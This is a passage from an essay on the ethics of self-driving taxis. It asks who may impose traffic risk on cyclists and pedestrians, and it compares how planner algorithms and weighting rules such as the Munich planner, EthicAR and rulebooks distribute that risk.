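
The simplest rule allows a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it. Hansson rejected this rule because it lets a benefit to one person justify endangering another. In his example, a chemical factory is leaking gas. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1 per cent chance of death each. Venting would kill ten people on average, far more than sending the repairman. Hansson thought a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

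The opposite rule allows a risk only if the person who bears it gains more from it than she loses. This would end all traffic, since a stranger's drive across Stockholm does not benefit a pedestrian there. Hansson therefore let people trade risks, so that you may expose me to the risk of your driving if I may expose you to the risk of mine. He then allowed trades between different risks, as when two people each live beside a factory whose products the other uses. Finally, he added a fairness requirement, because a society could otherwise give its dangerous work to a lower class that gained only slightly from belonging to that society. His final rule is that nobody should bear a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

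The idea of a bargain fits an adult who sometimes drives and sometimes walks better than it fits other people. A seven-year-old who walks to school along the taxi's route can't agree to anything and can't drive. She does benefit from traffic, because her parents can drive her to the doctor and lorries bring her food, so Hansson's rule may permit the risk she faces. But then the benefit alone justifies the risk, whether or not she accepts it. Children also bear a heavy share of the danger. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* cites World Health Organization figures listing motor crashes as the leading cause of death among children, teenagers and young adults.

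A blind pedestrian may gain more from driverless taxis than almost anyone, since she can't drive, but she is also less able to protect herself from a quiet electric car. A taxi that stopped further from the crossing and made a sound as it approached would give her the same mobility with less danger. Welcoming the taxis doesn't mean she accepts every detail of how they drive.

The bargain is hardest to defend to a man who walks everywhere and will never ride in one of these taxis. He imposes no comparable risk on anyone, so he has nothing to trade. The company's best reply is that its cars replace more dangerous human drivers, which makes him safer whether or not he rides. That would hold if the cars made pedestrians safer, but fewer deaths overall don't prove that they do, as Bonnefon and colleagues' example of the two car companies showed.

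These cases show that a company can sometimes justify imposing a risk without anyone's consent, as long as the people at risk get a fair share of the advantages. But many policies could pass that test. Suppose that every road user would be better off with taxis than without them, whether the taxis left cyclists 1.2 metres of space or 1.8 metres (the figures are invented). Hansson's rule permits both gaps, and he admitted that it needs to be made more specific. Somebody still has to judge what counts as a fair share and choose between the two gaps.

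### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

The people at risk have a claim to join in that choice if the all-affected principle is correct. This is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a version of it in 2007 as an answer to an old puzzle about democracy. Before a group can vote on anything, somebody has to determine who belongs to it, and the group can't do this by voting. Countries mostly decide membership by territory or nationality. Goodin thought the best reason for doing so was that people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. If that is the reason, who takes part should depend directly on whose interests are affected.

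The principle includes far more people than it first seems to. Who a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, Goodin included everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means almost everyone in the world for almost every decision. The taxi's policy affects the cyclist, the van driver and the passenger, but also the dentist who waits when the passenger is late, and cyclists in every other city where the company uses the same software. If all these people had an equal say, the cyclist on the narrow street would have very little influence.

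Nozick had a different objection. A woman's choice among four suitors may affect each of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote on whom she marries, so having a lot to lose isn't enough. Unlike the cyclist, who already has a claim to the safety of her own body, the rejected suitors lose something that was never theirs. Combining this point with Hansson's right gives the narrower principle that people have a claim to help set a policy when it exposes them to serious physical danger from which they have a prima facie right to be free. This principle excludes the dentist but includes the cyclist, the van driver and the passenger. It also includes many other people who use the same streets, but a city could at least identify them.

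A rival view holds that only people bound by a decision are owed a say in it. On this view, laws need the participation of the people under them because the state commands those people and punishes them if they disobey. A company's software can't give the pedestrian orders or fine her, so she has no claim to help write it. She does have a claim against the state that licenses the taxis, and she already has a vote if she is an adult citizen, but the child and a tourist on a hired bicycle do not.

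The difference between commanding people and endangering them is less sharp on an actual street. The law forbids residents to obstruct or damage the taxis, and those who slashed tyres in Chandler risked prison, so the state backs the company's policy with force. The company also affects where people can safely walk. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this power domination, a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone dominates you if he can interfere with your choices and you have no control over whether he does. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind.

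Maheshwari and Nyholm look for unequal power, dependence and arbitrariness. The cyclist can't expose the company to similar danger, can't avoid its taxis without giving up the street, and can't control how they drive. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) contrasts people like her with the taxi's passengers, who also depend on the developer but chose to get in. Other road users can stop the company from operating only by campaigning for a law against it.

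A pedestrian facing a company's software therefore qualifies for a say even under the narrower form of the all-affected view. The rival view covers her only through the state, unless we count private control over where she can safely walk as a kind of rule. That extension seems reasonable for adults, whose relations Pettit's theory was meant to describe, but Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that the theory explains less well what is wrong with endangering children. The seven-year-old's claim rests on her interest in staying alive, and an adult will have to make it for her.

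### Human drivers never asked anyone

A sceptic can point out that human drivers routinely pass cyclists without consulting them. Philosophers have paid little attention to the ethics of driving, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, and most people assume that driving is a clear case of permissible risk. If human drivers don't have to consult cyclists, it is hard to see why the operator of a self-driving fleet should have to.

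Maheshwari and Nyholm consider a version of this objection, that their account seems to condemn ordinary driving and even a game of frisbee in a crowded park. They reply that everyday risks may involve some domination, which is a reason against imposing them, but that the benefits often outweigh this reason. The reply doesn't distinguish everyday risks from those of self-driving taxis very well, because a company can claim large benefits for its taxis too.

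A better answer is that a single decision sets how a whole fleet drives, so whoever makes it is, as Thoma argued, deciding about the total harm. Suppose a driver overtakes 500 cyclists a year and habitually passes ten centimetres too close, which adds one chance in ten million of killing the cyclist on each pass (all these figures are invented). The habit will kill someone about once in 20,000 years of driving. In a fleet that overtakes ten million cyclists a year, the same habit will kill about one person every year.

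As the sceptic may answer, 20,000 human drivers with this habit would also kill one person a year, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. But nobody sets a policy for those drivers. Each of them judges the gap in a second or two, with no time to consult anyone, whereas the company has months to publish a proposal and hear objections. If the policy comes from a trained network and contains no written figure, the company can still measure the gaps its cars leave and put those up for discussion.

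The public does have some say over human driving. Elected legislators, whom pedestrians can vote for, usually make or delegate the rules that cover all drivers, such as speed limits and the minimum distance for passing cyclists. The law leaves more specific decisions to drivers' judgement. A fleet's standing policy is also a general rule, but a company makes it. The comparison with human drivers therefore supports the Chandler residents, since the public normally has some part in making rules that apply to everyone on the road.

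When the company sets its policy, nobody knows which cyclist will die as a result next year. That person can't speak up in advance, so cyclists can only object as a group. Hansson notes that societies spend far more on rescuing people they can identify, such as trapped miners, than on saving an equal number of unknown people through prevention.

Market pressure does little to protect them, because the company loses nothing if the man who never rides boycotts it. Passengers might object on his behalf, but only if they knew about the danger, and small increases in risk are hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of disease can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10 per cent or more. A software update that raised cyclists' deaths by 5 per cent might similarly go unnoticed in the casualty figures.

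Elections give adult residents some influence, which the argument's third premise ignores. But Maheshwari and Nyholm report that companies moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter rules, and that no law required anyone to consult Arizona's residents. With a small correction, the premise would say that residents have some influence over the government, but not over the policy that determines how close self-driving cars come to them.

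### Protection without participation

Many people would be content to let others decide. Passengers don't vote on the thickness of an aircraft's wing, and few would want to. They want competent engineers, a strict inspector and compensation if something goes wrong. Pedestrians might likewise be entitled to safe self-driving taxis without being entitled to help design them.

Douglas and colleagues give this view some support. They think people who make decisions about a risky technology have obligations to those it endangers and must answer to them for those decisions. These responsibilities, together with the law, can keep dependence from turning into domination.

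Whether that is enough depends on what makes power arbitrary. Douglas and colleagues quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who considers power arbitrary to the extent that no effective and commonly known rules constrain it. By this definition, a published minimum gap that the police enforce would protect the cyclist from domination even if she had no part in writing it. Pettit requires more, because he counts power as arbitrary unless the people under it have some control over how others use it.

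Pettit's demand looks excessive for aircraft wings but more reasonable for the taxi. Suppose a regulator requires a generous gap between the taxi and a cyclist this year, then quietly reduces it next year after a meeting with the company. The cyclist was safe only as long as the regulator wished. For her protection to last, she needs at least a right to know about the change, object to it and get an answer, which is a modest kind of participation.

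The taxi also differs from the wing because everyone on an aircraft wants the wing to hold, whereas on the narrow street, what is safest for one person leaves another less safe or delayed. Engineers can find out how often each policy leads to a collision, but they can't determine from their expertise how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth. The case for protection is convincing for a minimum level of safety, which a majority in a hurry should not be able to vote away, but much less convincing for the disputed choices above that minimum.

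### Putting the risk on those who created it

People would have less to dispute if morality already determined who should bear the danger. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that when an accident becomes inevitable, whoever is responsible for the danger should, other things being equal, bear the harm.

Kauppinen imagines three students who race home from a party, leap over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Steering towards Sven would minimise harm, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students created the danger and Sven had no part in it. In a second case, misleading signs have sent three marathon runners onto a road open to traffic. They had no way to know about the danger, so Kauppinen thinks they are in the same moral position as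 the man on the footpath, and the driver should steer towards him.

The students and the runners differ in their responsibility. In Kauppinen's sense, a person is responsible for a dangerous situation if she acted voluntarily, could have known that her action created a real risk of it, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden. She is then liable to bear the harm, which means that others don't violate her rights by directing it towards her. Being liable doesn't mean that she deserves the harm or is to blame.

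On this account, a self-driving car should by default direct the larger share of the risk towards its user. In one example, Jerry looks after his car carefully, but a freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is slightly liable because he chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine and knew that it might endanger someone. Janey isn't liable at all. If Jerry were steering, he might be allowed to save himself, because he may not be morally required to give up his life. The programmer doesn't have that excuse, because they aren't in danger and have no special duty to Jerry. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey, to reflect how small Jerry's responsibility is.

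The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would object that Jerry did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may free Jerry from blame but not from liability. This seems right, because we often expect people to bear the costs of a gamble they were entitled to take.

A more serious difficulty is that a car can't tell a reckless student from a lost runner. Kauppinen concedes this and offers two compromises. Society could accept some unjust injuries to reduce injuries overall, or human drivers could take over in crowded places, though that isn't possible in a driverless taxi.

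Kauppinen's principle is also less definite in the case of the narrow street. Unlike Janey, the cyclist chose to ride in traffic and could have known that a driver might have to choose between her and someone else. But she isn't much like Jerry either, because her bicycle endangers other people far less than a car does, and the bus might have taken her an hour longer. Her liability depends on how risky cycling has to be to make her liable, and on what alternatives she could reasonably have taken. Reasonable people disagree about both, and a cyclist will know more about the alternatives than a programmer does.

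So the account gives developers a good reason to protect people outside the car by default, and it rules out most selfish settings. But the cyclist still has a claim to be heard, because someone has to decide how to apply the account to her. Much would remain to be settled, including the four-in-five figure, which Kauppinen offers only as a suggestion.

### Rules that everyone could accept

Another way to do without votes is to require that the rules be justifiable to everyone under them. The idea comes from John Rawls. He thought that because people in a free society will continue to hold different religious and moral views, basic political rules should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. The philosophers Claudia Brändle and Michael Schmidt have applied his approach to how self-driving cars handle crashes and distribute risk in ordinary traffic. A policy based on strict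 utilitarianism alone would not meet this standard, because many reasonable people reject utilitarianism.

This standard rules out many justifications. A cyclist couldn't be expected to accept "Our passengers pay us and cyclists don't" as a reason for passing her closely. Under T. M. Scanlon's related test, which Kauppinen uses, a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject it, and each person's objection is considered separately instead of being added to others'. The blind pedestrian could object that a policy relies on her seeing the car. If a small change would meet her objection, the convenience of a thousand passengers wouldn't outweigh it.

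But more than one policy will usually meet the standard. Hansson raised this problem about agreements that people would make in an imagined fair situation. The debate after Rawls showed that people can disagree about how to choose under risk even when they are all thinking fairly. A cautious person wants to limit the worst outcome, while another wants the best average result. Both could accept reasons of the right kind and still prefer different gaps. We therefore still need a procedure for choosing among the policies that nobody can reasonably reject.

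Somebody also has to find out what people could accept. An official who has never crossed a road without seeing it may sincerely believe that a blind pedestrian has no reasonable objection to silent taxis. The obvious way to check is to ask her, so in practice public justification requires listening to her, though it may not require her vote.

A more political approach to self-driving cars avoids some of these problems. Johannes Himmelreich, whom Kauppinen cites, observes that trolley cases concern individual morality, whereas regulating the cars requires political choices. We can then ask which institutions could make a legitimate choice while people continue to disagree, instead of looking for the one correct answer to each dilemma. Public participation is one of the usual ways to make a political choice legitimate, so this approach gives little reason to exclude the public, even though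 it is sometimes presented as a reason not to survey them about trolley cases.

### How strong a say

The premise that fleets impose risk on people without their agreement is sound. But lack of consent alone would condemn all traffic, so the premise's moral force depends on Hansson's condition of a fair system. The premise that people under such a policy have a claim to help set it holds for those it seriously endangers, and for choices that remain open once basic safety is secure, but not for everyone it affects. The premise that existing channels don't let people help in this way is true of the detailed policy, though less true of the laws around it.

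In the taxi's case, these premises would support setting a public minimum for the passing gap and making the company disclose the gaps its cars actually leave. Cyclists and pedestrians, or people acting for those who can't speak for themselves, could challenge the policy and receive reasons. Where several gaps were safe enough, they would also help choose among them, by voting themselves or through representatives with votes. A hearing alone would not be enough for that choice, because the company could listen and still keep its policy. The argument doesn't require everyone to have an equal share in the decision. The man who never rides would have some say in how the taxis pass him, but his refusal alone couldn't keep them off his street.

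## Giving affected people a weight in the machine's calculation

A developer can protect the cyclist without consulting her by having the taxi's software count the risk to her. The planner, the part of the software that picks the taxi's path, combines the risks to different people into one score. The rule it uses to combine them can give one person's risk more weight than another's. Two developers who agree about every risk may still choose different rules, and their taxis will then treat the same cyclist differently.

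### The taxi's three options in numbers

Suppose engineers have estimated the danger of each option on the narrow street. The table shows invented figures for serious injuries per million manoeuvres.

| | Passenger | Cyclist | Van driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passing close** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| **Passing wide** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| **Waiting (20 seconds)** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

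A planner that minimises total injuries, as in Goodall's formula, passes close, because that causes 10 injuries per million passes rather than 11. A planner that minimises the highest risk to any one person passes wide, because the highest risk is then the van driver's 5 rather than the cyclist's 8. The close pass causes fewer injuries overall, but the cyclist bears four-fifths of the risk.

The developer could also keep the total and give the cyclist's risk extra weight. If the software multiplies her risk by w, the two scores are

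$$\text{close} = 1 + 8w + 1 = 2 + 8w \qquad\qquad \text{wide} = 4 + 2w + 5 = 9 + 2w$$

Passing close scores worse when 6w is greater than 7, so any weight above 7/6 makes the taxi pass wide. The developer only has to count an injury to the cyclist as about 17 per cent worse than an injury to anyone else. A modest error in the estimates would have the same effect. If the cyclist's risk in a close pass were really 9.5, passing wide would score better even without the weight.

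Passing wide also puts people at risk, but they are easy to forget because they are further away. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, recounts that a Waymo taxi drove on the wrong side of the road for almost half a minute to get past unicyclists and scooters. Anyone coming the other way would have faced the danger instead of the riders.

Waiting is at least as safe as either pass for all three people, so all of these rules rank it first. But it delays the passenger by 20 seconds, which adds up to about 5,600 passenger-hours over a million trips. Compared with passing close, waiting avoids 7 serious injuries over those trips, or one for about every 800 hours of delay. Those 800 hours are spread across about 143,000 passengers, who each lose 20 seconds.

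Waiting looks worthwhile on these figures, but the calculation ignores the time of drivers stuck behind the taxi and assumes that none of them loses patience and overtakes. If such overtaking caused more than 7 extra injuries per million waits, waiting would be more dangerous than passing close. The result also depends on the cyclist's weight. With a weight of 2, the 7 injuries avoided count as 13, and the passenger time spent per weighted injury falls to about 430 hours. A developer who sets both the weight and the value of a passenger's time therefore decides whether the taxi waits.

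### Estimating each person's risk

Real planners have to calculate figures like these while the car is moving. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner they built at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and released as open-source software. TUM (2023) called it the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices.

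At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity, based partly on whether they avoid collisions and keep the risk acceptable. From the highest level that contains any paths, it picks the path with the lowest cost. The car follows that path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

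The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do her. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. The planner then calculates the probability of a collision from this prediction, the car's planned positions, and the shapes of the car and the road user.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change the person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

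$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

where m is mass and u is the speed at which the two approach each other. The planner works out u from both road users' speeds and the angle between their directions of travel, and the fraction divides it according to mass. Suppose a two-tonne taxi doing 30 km/h runs into a cyclist who is doing 15 km/h in the same direction and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle (invented figures). They meet at 15 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 14.4 km/h and the taxi's by about 0.6, so the same collision is some 22 times more abrupt for her.

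A second formula converts the change of speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm as the probability of a serious injury, which they model with an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for gentle collisions and approaches 1 for violent ones. Using American crash records, they fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle to protect them. They left out age, sex and quality of life, partly because it would be illegal in many countries for a car to take these into account.

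A cyclist who is in danger now will probably still be in danger a tenth of a second later, so adding up the planner's collision probabilities at successive moments would count the same danger many times. Instead, for each person, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm at each moment along the path and takes the highest result as that person's risk.

### From many risks to one score

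Geisslinger and colleagues combine these risks in a cost function with four terms:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk to everyone the car has detected, and J_E is the average difference in risk between any two of them. J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and J_R is a discount for people responsible for the danger. The weight w in front of each term determines how much that principle counts. In normal driving, the planner also adds penalties for discomfort and slow progress.

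The table applies the first two terms to the taxi.

| | Average risk | Average difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passing close** | 3.33 | 4.67 | 8.00 |
| **Passing wide** | 3.67 | 2.00 | 5.67 |
| **Waiting** | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The average alone favours passing close, as the total did. Adding the equality term makes passing wide the better of the two passes, because a wide pass spreads the danger more evenly. The result reverses even if the equality term's weight is only a little more than one-eighth of the average's weight. The cyclist benefits even though the software contains no reference to cyclists.

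But the equality term can also make a planner put someone at greater risk when this helps nobody. Suppose the taxi could wait in a slightly different position that exposed the van driver to 1 injury per million instead of 0 and changed nothing for anyone else. The average risk would rise from 1.00 to 1.33, but the average difference would fall from 1.33 to 0.67. With equal weights, the sum would drop from 2.33 to 2.00, so the planner would choose the new position. This can't happen if the equality term has less than half the weight of the average. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests.

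Kirchmair and Paulo made a broader complaint of this kind about the Munich planner in 2023. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argued that the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain situations. Such conflict isn't a fault in itself, since people who care about both fairness and total harm also have to trade one for the other. But it means that the list of principles settles very little until somebody chooses a numerical weight for each one.

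The third term, for the greatest possible harm, helps the cyclist less than its name suggests because it measures how bad a collision would be but not how likely it is. A taxi that hit her would do much the same damage whether it had planned to leave her one metre or two, so the term mostly favours slowing down. The wider gap helps her by making a collision less likely, which the other terms have to account for.

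The discount for responsibility follows Kauppinen's idea that people who create a danger should bear more of it. The planner gives each road user a number between 0 and 1 and removes that share of her risk from the average. Geisslinger and colleagues keep this number below 1 because her risk would otherwise not count. Motorised road users get a small number for bringing a heavy, fast machine into traffic. On the narrow street, a responsibility of just over one-seventh for both the passenger and the van driver would make the average favour passing wide, as a weight above 7/6 on the cyclist did.

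The planner also gives less weight to road users who break traffic rules. It works out the area that each person could legally and physically reach in the next few seconds, and treats her as responsible for a collision outside it. This is partly meant to deter people from stepping in front of cars they know will brake, but it could also reduce the protection given to a cyclist who swerves across a line to avoid a pothole.

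The planner also applies a maximum acceptable risk, separate from the cost function. It may choose a path above this limit only if nothing better is available, and it then ignores comfort and progress until it finds a valid path again. In one illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them. For the taxi, a limit of 6 injuries per million for any one person would rule out passing close. A limit of 4 would rule out both passes, so the taxi would have to wait however late the passenger was.

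A limit of this kind may protect the cyclist better than a weight, because enough saved time can outweigh even a heavily weighted risk. A limit is also easier to explain to the public. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose a figure. They thought the danger that human drivers pose today could be a first indication of where to set the limit, but that people would probably demand considerably more safety from a machine.

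### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios set in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the rest were made by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

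Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of people. The ethical planner exposed other road users to much less risk than the selfish one, and the difference was largest for pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to the car was similar under both. The ethical planner shifted some risk from people outside the car to its occupants, but the risk to those outside fell by more than the occupants' risk rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the higher risk, because collisions hurt them most.

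In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, however, total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the favourable result then depends on the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce. The crashes were the only independent check, and they did not show that cyclists were better off under the ethical planner than under the selfish one.

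Tolksdorf and colleagues also objected that the Munich planner estimates risk from the car's point of view, using the car's data about other people, who may know much less about the car. The taxi has a full view of the cyclist, but she may not know that it is there. They further claimed that the planner overlooks that a collision can hurt one party more than the other. This criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula depends on the masses of both parties and treats cyclists separately.

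Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. The second depends on how well that person can predict what the car will do. An egoistic setting minimises only the car's risk, an altruistic setting only the risk to others, and a collective setting the average of the two. The team tested these settings in 683 scenarios of junctions, merging lanes and highway traffic. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

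This consideration slowed the car only slightly. In the 547 junction scenarios, it covered about 1 per cent less distance under the collective setting than under the egoistic one. The car also adjusted its driving to how predictable it was to others. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and took a larger gap behind them when they could not. A taxi that drove this way would be more careful around a cyclist who hadn't seen it.

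The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk, because it put the car in a lot of danger and reduced the risk to others barely more, if at all, than the collective setting did. At the junctions, the altruistic car even came closer to other vehicles on average than the egoistic one. The cyclist's weight can therefore be too high as well as too low. A very large weight would send the taxi towards the van to reduce her risk only slightly.

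These percentages should be read with some caution. Methods for predicting how other people perceive a car are still at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set those people's uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. The other vehicles in the simulation also didn't react to the car, so a driver's failure to notice it affected only the planner's estimate and couldn't cause or prevent a crash. The scenarios also provide little evidence about bicycles.

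### A planner that learns to stay behind

A case close to the taxi's appears in Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. They trained a driving program named EthicAR by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error by collecting rewards and penalties. The rewards were for ordinary good driving, such as making progress and arriving. Risk was a separate cost, made up of the average, equality and greatest-harm terms from the Munich planner. The training problem was

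$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

where π is the driving policy, J the expected reward, D the expected total cost and η a limit that the researchers chose. During training, the software multiplies any excess over the limit by a penalty factor and adjusts the factor as it learns. This factor does the work of the 800 hours in the taxi example, because it fixes how much progress the car gives up to reduce risk. But nobody writes it down in advance. It emerges from the limit and the training data.

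Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public data and tested it on 75 others. Dangerous moments were so rare in the data that the program at first learned little from them, so the researchers had it replay those moments more often.

Under the strictest limit, the considerate version posed an average risk of 0.071 to other road users, compared with 0.099 for a version trained to protect only itself and 0.398 for a standard version trained without the risk cost. Results varied so much across scenarios that the gap between the first two figures means little, but the gap between both of them and the standard version is much more convincing. The considerate version was also slightly safer for the car itself under two of the three limits Li and Okhrin tried, since keeping its distance from other people also keeps them away from the car.

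In one test scenario, the car followed a cyclist along a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist. Li and Okhrin point out that EthicAR did this without giving cyclists any extra weight in its risk calculation, and that developers could easily add one.

The details of the cost function make this result harder to interpret. To save computing time, the software first checks whether the predicted outlines of the car and the cyclist overlap, and sets the probability of a collision to zero if they don't. It therefore rates a pass that leaves 20 centimetres as no worse than one that leaves two metres, as long as the prediction is right. For cyclists and pedestrians, the prediction was the path they took in the recording with random noise added, and a car on the street can't know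 that path in advance. EthicAR may have learned to drive considerately around cyclists, but its cost function is poorly suited to measuring how much room they need.

All of these results come from simulation. None of the three teams reports a test on a public road, so we don't yet know how their planners would handle a real cyclist who looks over her shoulder, wobbles and changes her mind.

### Claims, worst-off people and ranked rules

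Some researchers have tried to protect people without adding up everyone's risk. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposed the ethical valence theory, in which every road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves. The strength of a claim depends on the harm an action threatens to do to the person and on her valence, a rank for how much consideration she should get. The vehicle also has a moral profile, a rule for settling conflicts between its occupants' claims and those of people outside.

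One such profile might put the strongest claim outside the vehicle first, as long as the occupants' danger stays below some limit. If the cyclist has the strongest claim and passing wide exposes the passenger to 4 injuries per million, the taxi may pass wide under a limit of 5 but not under a limit of 3. An advantage of using claims is that the cyclist's interest isn't lost in a total. But the theory doesn't specify the valences or the profile. Its proponents offered it as a flexible way to compute different moral positions and find out which of them the public would accept.

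Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) proposes a more definite method. His algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then selects the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Leben drew on Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. He argued that someone who might turn out to be the cyclist, the passenger or the van driver would want to make the worst position as good as possible. If the algorithm were applied to injury instead of death, it would choose passing wide over passing close.

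Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the worst-off person. In a hypothetical case, one path exposes a cyclist to 6 injuries per million and each of ten bus passengers to 1. Another path lowers the cyclist's figure to 5.9 but raises each passenger's to 5. The rule selects the second path because it is slightly safer for the cyclist, although it raises the total from 16 to 55.9.

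The thought experiment may not support the rule either. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people on the narrow street would face a 3.33 in a million risk of injury if the taxi passed close and 3.67 if it passed wide. If she cared only about avoiding injury, she would pick the close pass. She would choose the wide pass, as Leben does, only if she were unusually afraid of ending up in the worst position. His rule is better suited to breaking near-ties like this one, where accepting one extra injury per million spreads the risk much more fairly.

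Rulebooks replace weights with an order of priority. Andrea Censi and colleagues described them in 2019 for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, so they are closer to real vehicles than the planners above. Each rule measures how badly a path violates some requirement, such as avoiding injury, staying in lane or making progress. The developer ranks the rules, and a lower rule matters only when two paths score equally on the higher ones.

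Li and Okhrin mention a planner that applies a similar idea to people. It ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order. On the narrow street, the taxi would pass wide if the cyclist came first, and close if the passenger or the van driver did.

A ranking is easier to inspect than a set of weights, and it prevents many small conveniences from outweighing a serious danger. For the same reason, a ranking can be absurdly strict. If avoiding injury ranks above making progress, the taxi must wait 20 minutes to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting someone. Developers can prevent this by counting a risk as a violation only above a certain level, but they then have to choose the level.

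A developer can also leave two rules in a rulebook unranked. If the cyclist's safety and the van driver's safety are unranked, neither pass counts as better, and the software may take either. When people really do disagree, leaving the rules unranked is more honest than making up a number. But the taxi still has to act, and whatever breaks the tie will decide who bears the danger.

### Who sets the weight

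Numbers that look technical can contain judgements about whose safety matters. In Li and Okhrin's reward function, the learning program loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for running off the road. It gains 25 for reaching the destination. Li and Okhrin chose these numbers to make the program learn well and probably didn't mean them as a moral ranking. But they still affect what the program learns, and a cyclist might ask why the penalty for hitting her is no larger than the penalty for leaving the road.

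Researchers who design these planners mostly accept that the choice isn't theirs alone. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a consensus of all road users, and that different countries or even individuals might want different ones. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, later asked people for their preferences. Krügel thinks citizens should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable because they take part in traffic. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, observes that for now the companies that program the cars decide what counts as a fair distribution.

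A weight doesn't bind the company that sets it. The company could reduce the cyclist's weight from 2 to 1 because passengers had complained about slow journeys. She might never find out, since the change would be one number in a software update.

A weight also can't bring in harms that the calculation leaves out. The taxi's table has a column for the cyclist's serious injuries but none for the fright of a close pass, or for the days when she leaves her bicycle at home because the taxis scare her. Those may matter more to her than a small change in her chance of injury, but multiplying the injuries by 2 or by 20 won't add them to the sum. Someone else has decided what her interests are, as well as how much they count.

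## Asking people and combining their answers

Developers who don't want to choose the weights themselves could ask the public. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere opened in June 2016. It showed visitors imaginary crashes and asked them what the self-driving car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results.

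### The Moral Machine

In every dilemma, the car's brakes had failed and someone was going to die. In one, three elderly people were crossing the road against the signal. Staying on course would kill them, and swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and each session had 13 dilemmas.

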